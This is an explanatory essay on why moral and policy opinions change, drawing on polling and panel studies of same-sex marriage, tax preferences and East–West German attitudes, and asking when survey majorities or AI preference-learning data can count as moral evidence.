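# Why moral and policy preferences change, and how far present-day surveys can serve as moral evidence

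## What does an opinion survey record, and what might it be evidence for?

In 1996, 27% of American adults favoured legal same-sex marriage, and 65% did in May 2026, according to *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), which draws on the polling company Gallup's annual values survey. The economists Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007) that after reunification in 1990, East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did.

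Both facts are a problem for anyone who hopes to infer what is right from a poll. If whatever most people favour is right, then legal same-sex marriage was wrong in 1996 and had become right by 2026, and the state owed its citizens more in Leipzig than in Hanover. A thoroughgoing relativist can accept both conclusions, but anyone else needs to explain when a majority's answer deserves moral weight and when it only reflects the decade or country of the survey.

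An opinion survey puts the same questions to a sample of people and uses their answers to estimate what a whole population would say. Governments and newspapers treat the results as a guide to what the public wants, and AI developers now collect similar answers to train their systems. To judge what survey answers can show about right and wrong, philosophers need social science to explain why the answers change, because a change caused by better information deserves different treatment from one caused by fashion or fear.

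### Moral judgments, policy preferences and choices

A *moral judgment* is a view that something is right or wrong. A *policy preference* is a view about what the law or the state should do, and it combines moral judgments with beliefs about facts. It is consistent to hold one without its counterpart. For example, a person can think it wrong to lie to a spouse and still not want the police to investigate.

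Abortion is the standard example. Roughly half of Americans say that abortion is morally wrong in some situations but should still be legal, according to Pew Research Center's *Social and moral considerations on abortion* (2022). In Gallup's pooled surveys from 2013 to 2017, almost half called abortion morally wrong and only 20% wanted it totally illegal. Almost three in ten called it morally wrong but did not want a total ban. This group is smaller than Pew's probably in part because the questions differed, since Pew's figure concerns particular situations and Gallup's concerns abortion in general.

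Gallup deliberately asks about morality and legality separately. The questions in *Americans' Views on Abortion* include one on whether abortion should be legal under any circumstances, only under certain circumstances, or not at all. The moral question includes the phrase "Regardless of whether or not you think it should be legal", which Gallup (2024) also used for a long list of other issues. Separate questions are useful even when the two answers are similar, because the answers can change separately. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of Americans who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% to 64%, while support for legal same-sex marriage stayed at 71%. By 2026 the two figures were close again, at 62% and 65%.

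Researchers usually learn about moral judgments and policy preferences by asking people what they favour, and the answers are called *stated preferences*. Economists have often put more trust in *revealed preferences*, which they infer from what people choose when the choice has consequences. A man can tell an interviewer that he cares about the homeless without giving up anything to help them.

Choices need interpretation too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of how AI researchers use preferences, reviews evidence that people settle for good-enough options, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and choose differently depending on how a decision is framed. It also cites Armstrong and Mindermann's finding that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a person who pursues what they want from one who systematically works against it, and that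 favouring the simpler explanation does not help. An observer therefore has to assume something about how people go wrong before inferring what they want from their choices. Revealing choices are also scarce on most moral and policy questions, because nobody sets the national tax rate alone and a vote for a party covers many issues at once. Researchers therefore resort to asking people what they want.

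### One tax question, taken apart

Suppose an interviewer asks how much of each extra dollar the government should take from the highest earners, and one respondent answers 75% and another 33%. The higher answer doesn't necessarily mean that the first respondent cares more about equality.

Stantcheva, in *Understanding Tax Policy*, an economics article of 2021, gives a way to check. She models the answer as the rate that a respondent would set if they ran the tax system and the economy worked as they believe it does. Leave out two complications (waste in government, and the benefits or harms that top earners bring to everyone else) and her formula reduces to

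τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e)

where τ is the top tax rate that the respondent prefers. The letter g stands for the value that the respondent puts on an extra dollar for top earners, relative to an extra dollar for people in general. Someone who holds that luck should not decide incomes, and who thinks that luck made the rich rich, will set g low. The letter e is a belief about behaviour: the percentage by which top incomes would grow if the share that top earners keep after tax grew by one per cent. A respondent who thinks that high taxes reduce work, or encourage evasion, has a high e in mind. The letter a describes how far top incomes stretch upwards, and it equals 2 when the average top earner makes twice the income at which the top bracket begins.

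Suppose that a = 2 and that both respondents have the same value, g = 0.4. If the first believes that e is 0.1, her preferred rate is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75%. If the second believes that e is 0.6, his is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1.2), or 33%. Their preferred tax rates differ by 42 points even though they agree about fairness. Now add a woman who thinks that the rich largely deserve their money (g = 0.7) and that taxes affect their behaviour moderately (e = 0.3). Her rate is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.6), which is also 33%. A pollster would group her with the second respondent, an egalitarian who worries that the rich will stop working. If a newspaper article persuaded him that e is 0.1, his answer would rise from 33% to 75% without any change in his values.

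Even g reflects factual beliefs as well as values. It is an average over all top earners, so a respondent who wants to reward effort and discount luck has to guess how many of them were merely lucky. Answers about reform also depend on what people believe about the taxes already in place. Stantcheva imagines two people with the same ideal tax system in mind. One wrongly thinks that the present system is more progressive (takes a larger share of higher incomes) than the other does, and so may oppose a reform that the other supports.

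Less of the real disagreement about tax is factual than the algebra allows, at least in the United States. In 2019 Stantcheva surveyed 2,780 people about income tax and 2,360 about the estate tax, which falls on what the dead leave to their heirs. Beliefs about economic damage predicted people's views, but judgments of fairness and trust in government predicted them better, and also mainly divided Democrats from Republicans. She then showed short instructional videos to randomly selected respondents. A video about who gains and who loses raised support for more progressive taxes, as did one that set those gains against the economic costs, but a video about the costs alone had no effect.

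Other kinds of facts can still change people's opinions considerably. Stantcheva cites an earlier experiment in which Kuziemko and colleagues told respondents that only one household in 1,000 pays the estate tax, contrary to what most people believe, and support for the tax rose sharply. That rise seems unlikely to reflect a change in moral values. Overall support for a tax can shift by the same amount whether or not values have changed, so researchers need to ask separately about fairness and consequences to tell the difference.

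### Four uses of one percentage

Suppose a careful survey finds that 60% of adults favour a 50% top tax rate. People who cite this figure may be making any of four claims, and they often switch between them. They may mean that most adults favour the rate now, that most would favour it after reflection, that people would accept it as legitimate, or that it is right.

Even the claim about present opinion goes beyond the data, because it depends on the respondents resembling the public, understanding the question and answering honestly. In Stantcheva's income-tax sample, 48% of respondents had a four-year college degree, against 34% of the population, and 6% were Black, against 12%. She reweighted the answers to correct the imbalance, and the results hardly changed. She also left the topic out of the invitation so that people with strong feelings about tax could not opt in because of it.

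Nobody has observed what the public would think after reflection. In philosophy, a *considered judgment* is a moral judgment that someone makes with the relevant information, time to think, and no strong interest distorting it. An *idealised preference* is what a person would want if they were better informed and more reflective. Inferring either from today's 60% requires assumptions about what counts as reflecting well and how reflection would affect the answers. Stantcheva's videos illustrate the difficulty. A few minutes of explanation changed some people's answers, but whether it did depended on which accurate explanation they saw.

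The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that people already do some of this correcting in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that, in his view, we feel more for people who resemble us or live near us, but our judgments of character do not vary with distance. We learn to judge from a common point of view, by sympathising with everyone who has dealings with the person we are judging. We can't tell whether a survey respondent has done this in the few seconds before answering.

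Legitimacy is different again, because people often live under decisions they voted against. A taxpayer who wanted a 33% rate may pay 50% with little complaint if an elected parliament set it, but may resent a 33% rate imposed by decree. Acceptance often depends on the procedure, which a question about preferred outcomes leaves out. Inferring that people would accept a rule because most of them like it means assuming that the losing side will go along. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar distinction when they argue that the standards for AI systems should come from agreement among everyone with a stake in them, and warn that adding up preferences may not track what is acceptable.

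The step to what is right is the longest. In the best-known passage about it, Hume complained that moral writers reason for a while about what is, then pass without notice to what ought to be. Facts alone do not settle what anyone should do. The fact that 65% of Americans favour legal same-sex marriage supports the conclusion that the law ought to permit it only with a further premise, perhaps that law should follow the majority or that most people judge such matters well. Someone who holds the first premise can think a law should pass even though the majority is morally mistaken, while someone who relies on the second is treating the poll as a measure of what is right and has to defend its accuracy.

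Scholars disagree about how much Hume was claiming. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, no conclusion about values ever follows validly from purely factual premises, a thesis that the philosopher R. M. Hare endorsed under the name "Hume's Law". Other interpreters think Hume meant only that nobody could have discovered virtue and vice in the first place by reasoning alone, without feeling approval or disapproval. On their reading, a person who already has moral concepts can draw some moral conclusions from facts about how observers respond. One interpretation makes surveys even more relevant, because it holds that to call a trait good is to say that it tends to cause approval in a suitable observer. A poll can measure approval, but a suitable observer sets self-interest aside and takes up the common point of view, so the pollster still needs the premise that respondents do this.

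The missing premise only has to be a claim about likelihood. Majority support counts as evidence that a policy is right if majorities are more likely to support a policy when it is right than when it is wrong. Whether they are is open to argument, and the argument has to draw on what is known about why opinions change.

### Human answers as a training target

AI developers take a version of the same step when they use *preference learning*, which trains a system to produce what people choose or rate highly. Typically, people compare two of the system's outputs and pick the better one. A program then fits a scoring rule, or reward function, to those choices, assuming that people are more likely to pick an option the more they value it. Further training steers the system towards outputs that score well. The score is based on the stated preferences of particular people at a particular time.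 Treating it as a record of their considered judgments, or of what is right, requires the same further premises as treating a poll that way.

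## Why did attitudes to same-sex marriage change?

Support for legal same-sex marriage in the United States rose for a quarter of a century, from 27% to a peak of 71% in 2022 and 2023, and has since fallen slightly each year to 65%. Moral acceptance of gay or lesbian relations followed a similar path. It was 40% in 2001, when Gallup first asked, and peaked in 2022 before falling.

Most of the recent fall is among Republicans, whose support for legal same-sex marriage dropped from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026. Support among independents fell six points to 67%, while support among Democrats stayed at 87%. Moral acceptance shows the same split. Since 2022 it has fallen 21 points among Republicans, to 35%, and eight points among independents, to 64%, with no real change among Democrats, at 81%.

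There are therefore two changes to explain, a long rise in support across almost the whole population and a short fall concentrated in one party. The later polls are better moral evidence than the earlier ones if support rose because people discovered they had been wrong about gay couples, but hardly better if people only copied their leaders or if opponents learned to keep quiet.

### How unusual the change was

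Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, compared the change in support for same-sex marriage with changes in every other attitude he could track. He used 483 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults, each asked at least three times over at least ten years. On the median question, opinion moved by 5.4 percentage points between the first survey and the last. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 47.6 points, the largest shift of all, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. That was about 1.8 points a year, while opinion on 95% of the questions changed by less than one point a year. Rosenfeld also checked 187 questions from a separate series of election surveys going back to 1952, and on none of them had opinion moved both further and faster than on same-sex marriage, though a few attitudes to racial integration changed more quickly for a while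 in the 1960s.

Opinion on abortion is closer to the normal pattern. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to get a legal abortion, and in 2016, 43.9% did. A general drift towards liberal views can't explain why opinion moved so far on same-sex marriage and hardly at all on abortion, so Rosenfeld looks for causes specific to gay people. But counted from 1988, support for legal marijuana rose about as fast as support for same-sex marriage on one of his main measures. This weakens his argument, because a rapid rise can evidently have other causes.

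Support also rose faster after 2004. Burge (2019), who counts the same survey's answers slightly differently, puts it at 12.4% in 1988 and 29.6% in 2004, the next time the GSS included the question. It then reached 46.4% in 2010, 56.5% in 2014 and two-thirds in 2018, a rise of about 37 points in 14 years, compared with 17 points in the previous 16.

Moral judgments and policy preferences were more closely aligned on same-sex marriage than they are on abortion. Rosenfeld found that only 13% of 2006 GSS respondents who said gay sex was "always wrong" wanted same-sex marriage to be legal, compared with 41% of those who chose "almost always wrong" and 84% of those who chose "not wrong at all".

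### New generations and changed minds

A population's opinion can change because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Sociologists call this *cohort replacement*, a cohort being the people born in the same span of years. Opinion can also change because people change their minds, which is called *intracohort change*. If replacement explained the whole change, nobody would have been persuaded, and each poll's result would depend only on how many members of each generation were alive at the time.

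To estimate the two parts, researchers often use a method that the sociologist Glen Firebaugh described in 1989. It works with surveys that question different people each time, if respondents give their year of birth. Researchers fit a straight-line formula that predicts the answer from the survey year and the birth year. The coefficient on survey year is the expected difference in answers between people born in the same year but surveyed one year apart. Multiplying it by the number of years between the first and last surveys gives the intracohort change. The coefficient on birth year is the expected difference between people surveyed in the same year but born one year apart. Multiplying it by the change in average birth year gives the contribution of cohort replacement.

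Baunach (2011), in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, studied a period in which opposition fell by 19 points, from 71% to 52%. She attributes about two-thirds of the fall to people changing their minds. Some invented coefficients show how a split like this comes about. Suppose that opposition fell by 0.7 points with each survey year, and was 0.4 points lower for each later year of birth. Eighteen years went by. Suppose that the average birth year moved forward by only sixteen, because the adult population was getting older. Then:

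intracohort change = 0.7 × 18 = 12.6 points

cohort replacement = 0.4 × 16 = 6.4 points

Changed minds and replacement add up to 19 points, and changed minds make up 66% of that total. With replacement alone, opposition in 2006 would still have been about 65%.

*Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships* (Kranjac and Wagmiller, 2021) applied the method to an older survey question, which asks whether sex between two adults of the same sex is wrong. The share of Americans who answered "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018, almost entirely after 1990. Kranjac and Wagmiller divided these years into three periods, the last of which covers the legalisation of same-sex marriage, first in Massachusetts and eventually nationwide.

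| Period | Intracohort change (points) | Cohort replacement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| Whole period | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The parts do not add up exactly to the observed change, because opinion did not move in a straight line, but the pattern is clear. New generations moved the average towards acceptance throughout, but until 1991 people within each generation became less accepting, which cancelled this out. In the last period, people changing their minds contributed more than twice as much as newer generations replacing older ones.

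Kranjac and Wagmiller also repeated the analysis after adjusting for changes in the population's make-up, including its education, religious attendance and political views. The estimated change within cohorts was almost the same, but the part attributed to cohort replacement was 46% smaller over the whole period. Nearly half of the apparent gap between generations is therefore associated with measurable differences between them, such as younger generations having more schooling and attending church less.

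One ambiguity remains however many people researchers interview. An answer may depend on the respondent's age, on what is happening in the year of the survey (a period effect), and on when the respondent grew up (a cohort effect). Age is simply survey year minus birth year, so the three can't vary independently. Let p, c and a be the gain in acceptance for each additional year of period, birth and age. Their combined effect is

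p × survey year + c × birth year + a × (survey year − birth year)

which is the same as

(p + a) × survey year + (c − a) × birth year

Researchers can use the surveys to estimate p + a and c − a, but not p, c and a separately. In the invented example, p + a is 0.7 and c − a is 0.4. If age makes no difference, the period effect is 0.7 and the cohort effect is 0.4. But if people become slightly less accepting with each year of age, so that a is −0.2, the period effect is 0.9 and the cohort effect is only 0.2. Half of the apparent generation gap would then be due to age, and would disappear as the young grew older.

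The negative figure for 1973–1991 is ambiguous in this way. Kranjac and Wagmiller read it as people becoming less accepting as they grew older, but a period when people of all ages became more hostile would produce the same figure. Rosenfeld reports that the share who called gay sex "always wrong" rose slightly from 74% in 1980 to 77% in 1988, during the early years of the AIDS epidemic. On either reading, average opinion within each generation changed, but the reason is uncertain.

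### Most opinions settle early

It is surprising that so many adults changed their minds about same-sex marriage, because on most questions they don't. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used a part of the GSS in which the same people answered the same questions three times between 2006 and 2014. They tested whether people who change an answer have changed their view or only departed briefly from a settled one. The third interview helps to distinguish the two. If people switched only because they wavered in the second interview or made a mistake in the first, about half of them will repeat their new answer in the third.

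One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second interviews. If they had only been wavering, about 129 would have been expected to give the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The difference suggests that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, changed their views for good. Kiley and Vaisey ran the same kind of test on 183 questions and scales. They found no sign of lasting change on 75 of them, and lasting change in at most 5% of the sample on each of the others.

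Kranjac and Wagmiller point out that views of gay people are an exception to this pattern, and so does *Opinions on Hard-to-Discuss Topics Change More via Cohort Replacement* (Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey, 2024). The exception may be larger than the test suggests, because Kiley and Vaisey's model leaves out any shift that moves the whole population in one direction, and a national move towards acceptance is partly such a shift.

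Individual views also moved less consistently than the national trend. Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* describes a survey that interviewed people in 2006 and again some years later. Of those who had rejected a restrictive definition of marriage in 2006, 28% accepted one in the second interview. About two-thirds of those undecided in 2006 had taken a side, and they favoured gay marriage by nearly two to one. These movements roughly cancelled out. Some were probably temporary fluctuations in people's answers, but two interviews are too few to tell how many.

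Three interviews over four years may also be too few to detect slow change. In *Change in personal culture over the life course*, Lersch (2023) used six long-running panels (surveys that return to the same people) and found that adults keep changing, although the changes are small compared with the lasting differences between people.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suspected that some opinions change mainly through cohort replacement, as new generations replace older ones, because the topics are hard to talk about. People may treat a sensitive belief as central to their outlook and refuse to reconsider it, or they may avoid the subject and so never find out that their neighbours have changed their minds. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey asked 802 people in eight countries to rate how difficult their compatriots would find it to discuss each of 56 survey questions, then compared the ratings with four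 decades of answers. In all eight countries, opinion on topics rated harder to discuss changed slightly more through cohort replacement. Their data cannot show which of the two explanations is right.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also report that, in most of these countries, views on whether homosexuality is justifiable changed mainly between generations. Their analysis measures something different from Baunach's, so the two results need not conflict. They test how well birth cohort alone predicts individual answers, compared with cohort and survey year together. Cohort alone can do well on that test even when every generation is changing its views. In their made-up example, in which generations start at different levels and all become more accepting, cohort alone has 72% of the explanatory power of cohort and survey year together. Firebaugh's method instead divides up the change in the national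 average, which is what needs explaining here.

### Knowing someone gay

Surveys that question a new sample each time can show that attitudes changed, but they are a poor way to find out why. In *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, Lee and Mutz (2018) used interviews with the same 1,378 Americans in 2008, 2014 and 2016. Each time, respondents chose between full marriage rights for gay couples, civil unions only, and no legal recognition. Lee and Mutz compared each person's answers over time, so nothing fixed about a person, such as their upbringing, can account for the results. They also subtracted the average change in the whole sample, so a suspected cause counted only if the people it affected changed their views more than everyone else did.

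The clearest result is that people who learned they had a gay friend or relative, having known of none before, became over 20 points more likely to favour full marriage rights. Psychologists have long argued that contact between members of different groups weakens prejudice when they meet as equals. Rosenfeld adds that contact works especially well against prejudice towards gay people, because others often know and like them before learning that they are gay.

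Religion and education mattered too. Respondents who stopped calling themselves born-again Christians became more than twice as likely to support same-sex marriage. Going from attending church more than once a week to never attending raised the predicted probability of support from 19% to 53%, and going from no high-school diploma to a bachelor's degree raised it from 22% to 46%. Few people changed this much within eight years.

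These effects therefore explain only part of the national trend. The share of respondents who knew of a gay friend or relative rose from 64% to 71%. If each new contact added 20 points to a person's likelihood of support, this rise would increase average support by only about a point and a half. In Lee and Mutz's fuller calculation, contact, religion and education together account for four of the 13 points by which support for full marriage rights grew in their sample. Contact may have had a larger effect, since their method would miss its continuing influence on people who already had a gay friend in 2008.

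Causation could also run in the opposite direction. Gay people choose whom to tell, and may have come out first to relatives who were already becoming more accepting. Churchgoers who disliked their church's teaching on homosexuality may have left because of it. Lee and Mutz fitted a second model that allowed for both possibilities, and contact and religion still appeared to affect opinion. They thought reverse causation was implausible for education, since people don't go to college because they have come to favour gay marriage. This makes contact the best-supported cause of the long rise in support, although the evidence is not experimental, because researchers can't randomly assign people gay relatives.

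The influence of contact with gay people gives some support to using polls as moral evidence, because contact can correct false beliefs. A woman who has heard all her life that gay people are dangerous gets better information when a trusted colleague comes out. But a father who wants his gay son to be able to marry may be moved by loyalty as much as by anything he has learned. Lee and Mutz asked only whether respondents had gay friends and relatives, so their results can't distinguish the effect of better information from that of loyalty.

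### What the law changed

The Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Much of the public already supported it. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) tested in two ways whether the ruling persuaded some of the rest.

Before the Supreme Court ruled on gay marriage, Tankard and Paluck ran an experiment in which more than 1,600 people read an article about the case, with different versions predicting different outcomes (ABA Journal, *Supreme Court decision on gay marriage shapes perception of social norms*). Those who read that a favourable ruling was likely thought that other Americans were more supportive, and became more supportive themselves. Tankard and Paluck then questioned 1,063 people five times around the time of the decision. After it, people thought that more Americans supported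 gay marriage, but their own opinions did not change. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?* adds that this happened among both liberals and conservatives.

The experiment is good evidence that news of a likely ruling can affect people's opinions under controlled conditions. The real ruling apparently changed only people's beliefs about one another's opinions, at least over the five months of the study. Those beliefs might still change people's own opinions later. They might also change what people are willing to tell an interviewer, in which case stated preferences would change first and private ones might never follow.

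Before the Supreme Court's ruling, 35 states and Washington, DC had legalised same-sex marriage at different times over 11 years. Ofosu and colleagues (2019) compared trends in anti-gay bias before and after each state legalised it. Bias was already falling, and it fell about twice as fast after legalisation, according to Courthouse News. In the 15 states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves, bias rose after the ruling.

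The staggered dates help to rule out national events as the explanation, since a television series or a presidential speech reaches all the states at once. But states may have legalised same-sex marriage when local opinion was about to shift anyway. Hehman, one of Ofosu's co-authors, acknowledges in an announcement from McGill University (2019) that the effect may run in both directions. In their panel, Lee and Mutz found no additional rise in support for same-sex marriage in states that had recently legalised it.

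*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of the research, finds that most studies link marriage rights with greater public support for gay people. Backlash also occurs. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, used a survey that was under way in Israel when the American ruling made the news. Whether people answered before or after the news was largely a matter of chance, and those who answered after it were more hostile to homosexuality. Together, these studies make it likely that laws affect attitudes, but the direction seems to depend on whether people see the law as their own.

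### Conversations on the doorstep

*When Contact Changes Minds*, an article by Michael LaCour and Donald Green that *Science* published in December 2014 and later retracted, reported an experiment with voters in California. It said that a single conversation with a stranger, a gay canvasser, had raised support for same-sex marriage for months afterwards. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla set out to build on the result. In May 2015, with Peter Aronow, they published a list of irregularities in the data which suggested that the survey had never taken place as described. LaCour could not produce the original data, and Green asked the journal to withdraw the article.

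Broockman and Kalla then ran a real experiment, reported in *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016). In South Florida, 56 canvassers spoke to 501 voters at their front doors. The researchers randomly assigned each voter to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. In the conversations about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether it helped them understand what transgender people go through. These voters were markedly less prejudiced than the others, and the difference lasted at least three months. They were also more likely to support a law against discrimination, even after hearing arguments against it. Whether the canvasser was transgender made little difference.

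This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything in the research on contact between friends. The exercise also encourages something like Hume's common point of view. But the experiment can't explain the national trend on same-sex marriage, because it concerned transgender people and very few Americans have ever had such a conversation. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable has since fallen, from 46% in 2021 to 38% in 2026.

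### Arguments that both sides accept

Rosenfeld's contrast between gay rights and abortion may be partly due to the arguments available on each issue, as Strimling and colleagues (2019) propose in *The Connection Between Moral Positions and Moral Arguments Drives Opinion Change*. They start from the finding that liberals and conservatives both care about harm and fairness, while appeals to loyalty, authority and purity persuade mainly conservatives. If one side of an issue has better arguments about harm and fairness, people of all politics should gradually move towards it, with liberals moving first. The bigger the advantage, the faster they should move.

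Same-sex marriage fits the theory well. Its supporters could point to couples the law treated unequally, while its opponents found it harder to name anyone a gay wedding harmed. On abortion, by contrast, both sides say they are protecting someone from harm. Strimling and colleagues tested the theory on 74 moral issues and 44 years of American polling, and found that opinion tended to move faster where one side had a larger advantage in arguments about harm and fairness.

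A correlation across 74 issues doesn't show that the arguments changed people's minds. Researchers have to rely on someone's judgment of which arguments suit which position, and anyone judging today has lived through the debate and knows which side gained ground. But Kranjac and Wagmiller cite some experimental research in which people became more favourable to marriage rights after reading a challenge to the idea that gay rights are a religious matter. They also note that public debate moved from religion towards civil rights as acceptance rose. More gay people were coming out in the same years, however, so timing alone cannot separate the effect of the arguments from that of contact with gay people.

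If Strimling and colleagues are right, the long rise in support deserves more moral weight than a change in fashion would, because people with different politics were responding to shared reasons. Whether the rise was also an improvement depends on whether those were the right reasons. The theory explains the years since 2022 less well, because support has fallen although the arguments about harm and fairness have not obviously changed.

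### The fall since 2022

Sampling error could account for some of the reversal. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that Gallup's 2026 poll questioned 1,001 adults and has a margin of error of four points. The margin for the difference between two polls of this size is nearly six points, about as large as the fall from 71% to 65%. Pollsters who word the question differently also get different levels of support. But chance is a less likely explanation for a run of small declines, or for an 18-point drop among Republicans, even though the margin for a single party is wider than the national one.

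Cohort replacement can't be the cause, because it works too slowly and has so far pushed opinion the other way. The example set by party leaders is a more plausible cause. Political scientists have found that people with no experience of an issue tend to follow politicians and other prominent figures they trust. Rosenfeld thinks this helped start the long rise. The share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell from 77.4% in 1991 to 66.1% in 1993, and in between Bill Clinton campaigned for president with promises on gay rights that no candidate of his standing had made before. The timing suggests a link, but many other things happened in those two years.

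Lee and Mutz looked for evidence that people changed their views to follow their leaders and did not find it. Barack Obama's support for same-sex marriage produced no extra change among Democrats or African Americans in their panel, and Pope Francis's more sympathetic tone produced none among Catholics. Republicans moved towards supporting same-sex marriage faster than Democrats did between 2008 and 2016, while their party officially opposed it. If Republican voters were simply following their leaders, their views should not have changed.

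For the years since 2022, the evidence is mainly timing and informed opinion. Gallup notes that the fall coincided with conservative leaders' campaign against diversity programmes. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* quotes Jeffrey Jones, a senior editor at Gallup, as saying that the 2024 election campaign "could have been part of this". The election campaign probably did not start the fall, because moral acceptance of gay relations had already dropped sharply by May 2023. The dispute over transgender rights began earlier. The share of Republicans who found changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 22% in 2021 to 5% in 2026, and some of the hostility towards transgender people may have spread to gay people. Conservative leaders may also have been following their voters' views.

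Support for same-sex marriage among Republicans may also have fallen between 2022 and 2026 partly because different people were in the party. If some supporters left and some opponents joined, the party's figure would fall without anyone changing their mind. But movement between parties can't lower the national figure, so it is at most part of the explanation. To measure its effect, researchers would need to question the same people before and after, as Lee and Mutz did, whereas Gallup draws a new sample each year.

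If party leaders turn out to be the main cause of the fall in support from 71% to 65%, the fall is little reason to think worse of same-sex marriage. Supporters who accept this argument would also have to give little weight to whatever part of the earlier rise began with Clinton's campaign.

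## Why do people in different countries want different taxes?

Norwegians pay higher taxes than Americans and are more in favour of equalising incomes. We can't tell from this comparison whether the taxes shaped the opinions or the other way round. To find out whether *institutions* (the laws, taxes, welfare systems and settled practices under which people live) affect what people want, researchers need two populations that were alike until someone gave them different institutions, and the populations of East and West Germany come close to that.

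### East and West Germans after 1990

The border between East and West Germany depended on where the Allied armies stood in 1945 and on what the Allies then agreed. Germans' views about the state did not affect it. Average incomes on the two sides had been almost identical before the war, but under communism incomes became much more equal in the East than in the West. In 1988 East German graduates took home 15% more than blue-collar workers, while in West Germany they took home 70% more. Then, in October 1990, the East abruptly adopted the West's political and economic system.

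Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that forty-five years of an intrusive state had mostly convinced East Germans that they could not do without it, rather than turning them against it. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, ill, old or in need of care. Answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces", and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for the state. They classed people by where they had lived before reunification, so someone who moved from Dresden to Munich in 1991 still counted as an East German.

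Self-interest alone would produce some difference, because easterners were poorer than westerners and poorer people gain more from a welfare state. But the gap remained among people with similar incomes, jobs, schooling and families. In 1997 easterners were still 14.8 to 17.8 percentage points more likely than similar westerners to give the state responsibility, depending on the question. High unemployment in the eastern states seems to account for perhaps a quarter to a third of that gap.

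Loyalty to the old regime doesn't explain the rest. In 2018 the panel's interviewers asked easterners about their lives under communism. Back in 1997, those who had joined the demonstrations and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990 had been clearly more favourable to the state than westerners on four of the five questions. They had evidently kept the regime's idea of what a state owes its citizens, even though they had helped to bring it down.

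Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found evidence for two explanations. Easterners were used to the state providing these things, and they were much more likely than westerners to think that social conditions determine how a person's life turns out. On either explanation, their answers reflect *endogenous preferences*, which are preferences partly produced by the institutions they might be used to judge.

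### Was communism the cause?

Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, question whether Germany's division was a natural experiment. They document differences between East and West from before the separation, and argue that the people who left the East were not typical of its population. About 19 million people lived in the Soviet zone in 1947, and around three million emigrated to the West before the Berlin Wall was built in 1961. If people who disliked state control were the most likely to leave, those who stayed would have favoured the state more on average even if nobody had changed their mind.

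Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln had anticipated some of this. They note that most emigrants probably left to rejoin their families or to share in the West's prosperity. They also note that in the 1898 elections the Social Democrats did about equally well in the future East and West. Other voters tended to choose the Catholic Zentrum party in the West and the Conservatives, who were less friendly to state intervention, in the East. If the two areas differed at that time, the future East was the one less favorable to state intervention.

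Their main reply is that the gap between East and West depends on how long people lived under communism. It is widest among people born before 1946 and much narrower among the young, as we would expect if each additional year under a system affects people's preferences. But the critics' explanations also predict a wide gap among the old, so this evidence is less decisive than it seems. The oldest easterners grew up in whatever distinctive culture the region had before the war, and most of the emigrants came from their generations.

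Changes within individuals are better evidence. Among 2,327 people who answered in 1997, 2002 and 2017, the gap between easterners and westerners narrowed clearly between 1997 and 2002 on three of the five questions, those about unemployment, sickness and care. A difference that dated from before 1945 should not have shrunk because the government changed in 1990, so something about living under common institutions was changing their minds. It is harder to tell how much of the original gap was due to communism, partly because nobody asked these questions before 1997. By then easterners had also been through seven years of rapid privatisation and job losses, which may have led them to value a safety net.

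### A convergence that slowed down

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated from the changes between 1997 and 2002 that the difference would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years. They attributed about a third of the convergence to cohort replacement and two-thirds to people changing their minds, a split similar to the one Baunach found for same-sex marriage.

The panel's interviewers asked the questions again in 2017, and the forecast now looks too optimistic. The gap had narrowed significantly further only on unemployment. On sickness it was 9.8 points, only 1.5 points less than in 2002. If each gap kept closing at its pace since 2002, the two sides would need another 98 years to agree on sickness and 208 to agree on care for the infirm. These figures show how far convergence had slowed, but they are not predictions.

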